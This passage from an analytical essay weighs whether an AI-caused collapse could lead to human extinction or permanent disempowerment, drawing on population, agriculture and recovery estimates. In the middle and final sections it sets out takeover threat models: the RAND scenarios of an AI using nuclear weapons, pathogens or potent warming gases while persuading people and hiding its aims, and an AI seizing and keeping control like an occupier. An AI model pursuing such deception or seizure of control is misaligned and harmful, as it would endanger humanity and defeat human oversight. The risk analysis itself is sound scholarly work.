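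As with AI models, the result depends heavily on the groups' fates being independent. Adding a 1% chance that something wipes out every group, such as a disease that reaches them all, would raise the chance of extinction from one in 3,000 to about one in 100. Rodriguez accepts that correlation would make her figures too low, but finds it very hard to imagine a catastrophe that affects the whole world equally. Even in a nuclear winter, people in New Zealand could probably fish and grow potatoes.

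If half of all people died, grain reserves shared equally would last the survivors only a week or two, but if 99% died, the reserves could last for years, according to the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). Survivors could use those years to learn to farm.

### Could AI cause extinction by accident?

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, approached extinction from the other direction. They supposed that an AI tried to kill everyone and examined whether it could succeed. The physical scientist Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

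The team thought that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A combination of engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. The team also considered an AI heating the planet with gases much more potent than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, could leave nowhere habitable.

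Vermeer writes that none of these scenarios "could happen by accident". The AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the relevant weapons or factories, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep working without human support so that it could kill the survivors after society collapsed. The planning model in the shared-fault example meets none of these conditions.

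This supports the sceptics less strongly than it may seem, because the team chose three threats that an AI could exploit on purpose and didn't test whether some other accident could cause extinction. Vermeer also thinks that people might unintentionally create an AI with all four abilities. Creating it would be an accident, but the danger afterwards would come from an adversary.

In *Extinction of the human species*, a literature review, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) finds it implausible that resource depletion and environmental damage would directly cause extinction, though they could make civilisation much less resilient. He suggests that extinction from pathogens may be most plausible when several causes combine. A collapse caused by AI could be one of those causes, because the survivors would have no vaccine factories and no way to watch for asteroids.

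### Food without industry

How many people survived the first few years would depend largely on how much food they could grow without industry. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated this for corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together supply 57% of the calories people eat. They built a statistical model relating the yield in each small cell of the world's farmland to its fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil. They used the model to predict yields after a worldwide loss of industry.

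In the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining fuel and chemicals, yields fell by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once those ran out, yields were 35% to 48% below today's. Some areas could lose up to 75% of their yields, with large losses in Europe, the Americas and parts of India, China and Indonesia. Most African countries lost less, probably because many of their farmers already use little fertiliser or machinery.

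If yields and population both fell by half, there would be as much food per person as now, and people could also eat the corn and soybeans that currently feed animals. But this assumes survivors would still plant the same fields, harvest them by hand and carry the food to those who needed it, which would be very hard in the first year. Moersdorf and colleagues also left out improved crop varieties for lack of data, so they think they probably underestimated the losses.

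In other ways their scenario is harsher than the shared-fault example. They considered causes such as a solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a globally coordinated cyberattack, or a pandemic so deadly that people stopped going to work. The first two can burn out large power transformers, which take 12 to 24 months to replace even with working factories. A model that leaves power stations idle doesn't destroy transformers, so farmers would exhaust their stocks only if grids or factories stayed shut down for a year or more.

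### How long might rebuilding take?

Societies have recovered from population collapses many times. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris et al., 2024) used radiocarbon dates from 16 regions over the past 30,000 years to roughly estimate population sizes, since larger populations leave more remains. It then measured how long populations that fell below their long-run trend took to return to it. Most downturns lasted between 100 and 500 years, and the longest about 2,000. Populations that had suffered more downturns tended to recover faster from later ones.

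This evidence is encouraging, but it covers regional downturns and measures population size rather than what people knew how to make. If experience of past downturns helps societies recover, a global industrial society has had very little of it.

In a later draft, Rodriguez estimated how long survivors who had lost even farming would take to regain modern technology. She expects them to resume farming within years, as long as the climate allows it, because people in several regions took it up separately after the last ice age. Industry is harder to judge, because the industrial revolution happened only once. She assumes that it would take 10,000 years on average to get from farming to industry, or 90,000 years if Britain was very lucky. She then adjusts for what survivors would inherit:

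| Inheritance | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Depleted resources, but leftover goods and scrap | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth, helped by basic hygiene and medicine | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | 2.7 to 90 times |

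Her best guess is roughly 100 to 3,700 years, which she gets by dividing 10,000 years by 90 and by 2.7. Her pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years comes from dividing 90,000 years by the same two numbers.

The largest adjustment, which she calls very speculative, is for institutions. Without it, recovery would be between about half as fast and nine times as fast as the first time, and the pessimistic range would become 10,000 to 165,000 years.

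Others expect a much faster recovery. One reader of the draft estimated about 200 years, arguing that the slow part of history was inventing things, and that survivors would have diagrams and working examples. Rodriguez warns that the draft is old and that parts of it are likely substantially wrong.

### Would humanity last long enough to recover?

Rodriguez concludes that humanity would have a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovering. That chance depends on how long recovery takes and on the risk of extinction in each year before then. If the yearly risk is *r* and recovery takes *T* years, the chance of extinction before recovery is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*.

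| Time to recover | Yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 | Yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 | Yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.01% | 0.7% | 1% |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 7% | 10% |
| 3,700 years | 0.4% | 23% | 31% |
| 33,000 years | 4% | 91% | 96% |

Her headline range uses the first risk, which Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from how long the genus *Homo* has survived natural dangers. They derived an annual risk of one in 14,000 from the shorter record of our own species. At that rate, humans would have had less than a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so it is better treated as an upper limit than as an estimate.

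Rodriguez also allows the time to recovery to vary, so some of her figures are more hopeful than the table's. At a risk of one in 14,000, she gives a 32% chance of recovery in the slowest pessimistic case, while the table implies about 9%. Her figure matches a calculation in which recovery has a one in 30,000 chance each year, so it sometimes comes early. At a risk of one in 870,000, the two methods give nearly the same result.

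At that lowest risk, the time to recover matters much less, since even 165,000 years would carry only about a 17% risk of extinction. The range of 97% to 99.99% therefore depends heavily on the assumption that survivors would face only natural dangers, and only slightly on her guesses about institutions.

ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the figure of one in 870,000 leaves out how natural threats might interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. This omission matters less if modern systems have already failed. The greater worry is that survivors would face dangers that earlier humans didn't, such as leftover weapons, engineered diseases and an altered climate. A yearly risk of one in 10,000 from these dangers would make a 3,700-year recovery much less certain.

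That risk probably wouldn't last for the whole period, though. Many nuclear warheads rely on tritium, a radioactive gas that decays by half about every 12 years, so without maintenance they would stop working properly. If the risk were one in 10,000 a year for the first 200 years and one in 870,000 a year for the next 3,500, the total would be about 2.4%. An engineered disease that kept circulating could be dangerous for longer, though survivors would tend to become more resistant to it. The risk would also rise again once people rebuilt enough industry to make new weapons.

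### What could make recovery stall?

People have already used the easiest deposits of many fuels and minerals, but Rodriguez thinks enough remains for at least one recovery. One surface coal mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what all of Britain produced in 1850. But that output requires enormous machines, and survivors with hand tools would dig far less. They could also make charcoal, use wind and water power, and melt down scrap metal from cities.

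A reader of her draft pointed out that expensive resources might prevent recovery, not just delay it. Industry frees people from poverty only if output grows faster than population. If costly fuel held output growth to 0.5% a year while the population grew by 1%, output per person would fall every year. Survivors could remain stuck in poverty even though they knew a richer world had existed.

Rodriguez is also less confident about what would happen if civilisation collapsed many times, because each recovery would use up more of the remaining resources. Even if the chance of recovery were 97% each time, humanity would have only about a 74% chance of recovering from ten collapses.

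Another concern is that most people no longer know how to feed themselves. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that ordinary people were often better off after past collapses, because they could return to farming or foraging and escape harsh rulers. He expects a modern collapse to be much worse, since most people now have specialised jobs and depend on global infrastructure. Similarly, more than 100 members of John Franklin's expedition died in the Arctic in the 1840s, although Inuit knew how to live there.

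Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people depend on subsistence farming. She concludes that if half of humanity died and at least a tenth of the remaining subsistence farmers could carry on, more than 50 million people would still know how to feed themselves. Many of them probably live in the African countries where Moersdorf and colleagues expect smaller losses. The people most likely to survive may therefore be those who rely least on AI now.

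Survivors would also have to preserve other knowledge for centuries. Most students end up a little less skilled than their teachers, and a small population produces few who surpass them, so skills can decline with each generation. This is how islanders in Vanuatu lost the ability to build seagoing canoes. Rodriguez thinks books would protect most of the essential knowledge, since the world has 2.6 million libraries, including about 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books are less useful for practical skills, but even a basic knowledge of germs and crop rotation would give survivors a large advantage over people in the past.

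Climate is the main reason she has become more pessimistic. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to today's levels. If survivors had to wait 250,000 years to farm successfully, they would have about a 25% chance of dying out first, even if the risk of extinction were only one in 870,000 a year. An AI failure wouldn't cause that warming, but it could happen in a world that was already warming.

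These obstacles make an unrecoverable collapse possible without an adversary. I would not give it an exact probability, because estimates depend on events that have never happened.

How likely a collapse is to be permanent depends mostly on how bad the climate is and which dangers outlast the collapse. Rodriguez's calculation doesn't fully account for either.

### Recovering technology but not freedom

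Survivors could also regain modern technology and use it to build a much worse society. Rodriguez expects many institutions and values to survive, because some have lasted for centuries or millennia. But none of them has been through a global collapse, so she may be too optimistic. One reader suggested that a catastrophe could favour the survival of less trusting people, and that a recovered society might have worse values and then use AI to lock them in. This reader guessed that such catastrophes would reduce humanity's long-term potential by roughly 10%.

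A harsh society isn't necessarily permanent. A society rebuilding without advanced AI would still need its people's cooperation, as past tyrannies did, and might have neighbours who could defeat it. It could become permanent later if its rulers developed machines that could replace the people they depended on.

A permanent bad state might not require a collapse. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, argues in its reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands, with nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150, roughly 0.01% of the population. The group argues that an AI that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to do anything else, including causing extinction.

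The Dutch regained their freedom after five years of German occupation because armies came from outside. If an AI controlled the whole world, nobody would be outside to help. But this argument is about an AI that actively works to seize and keep control, so it doesn't show that an accidental collapse could be permanent.

Without an adversary, a permanent bad state could result from the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. This seems more plausible than accidental extinction, because nothing has to kill billions of people or destroy the knowledge needed to rebuild. But it requires AI far more capable than the planning model in the shared-fault example. A collapse caused by that model might leave survivors in poverty for centuries, but the model wouldn't control the society they rebuilt.
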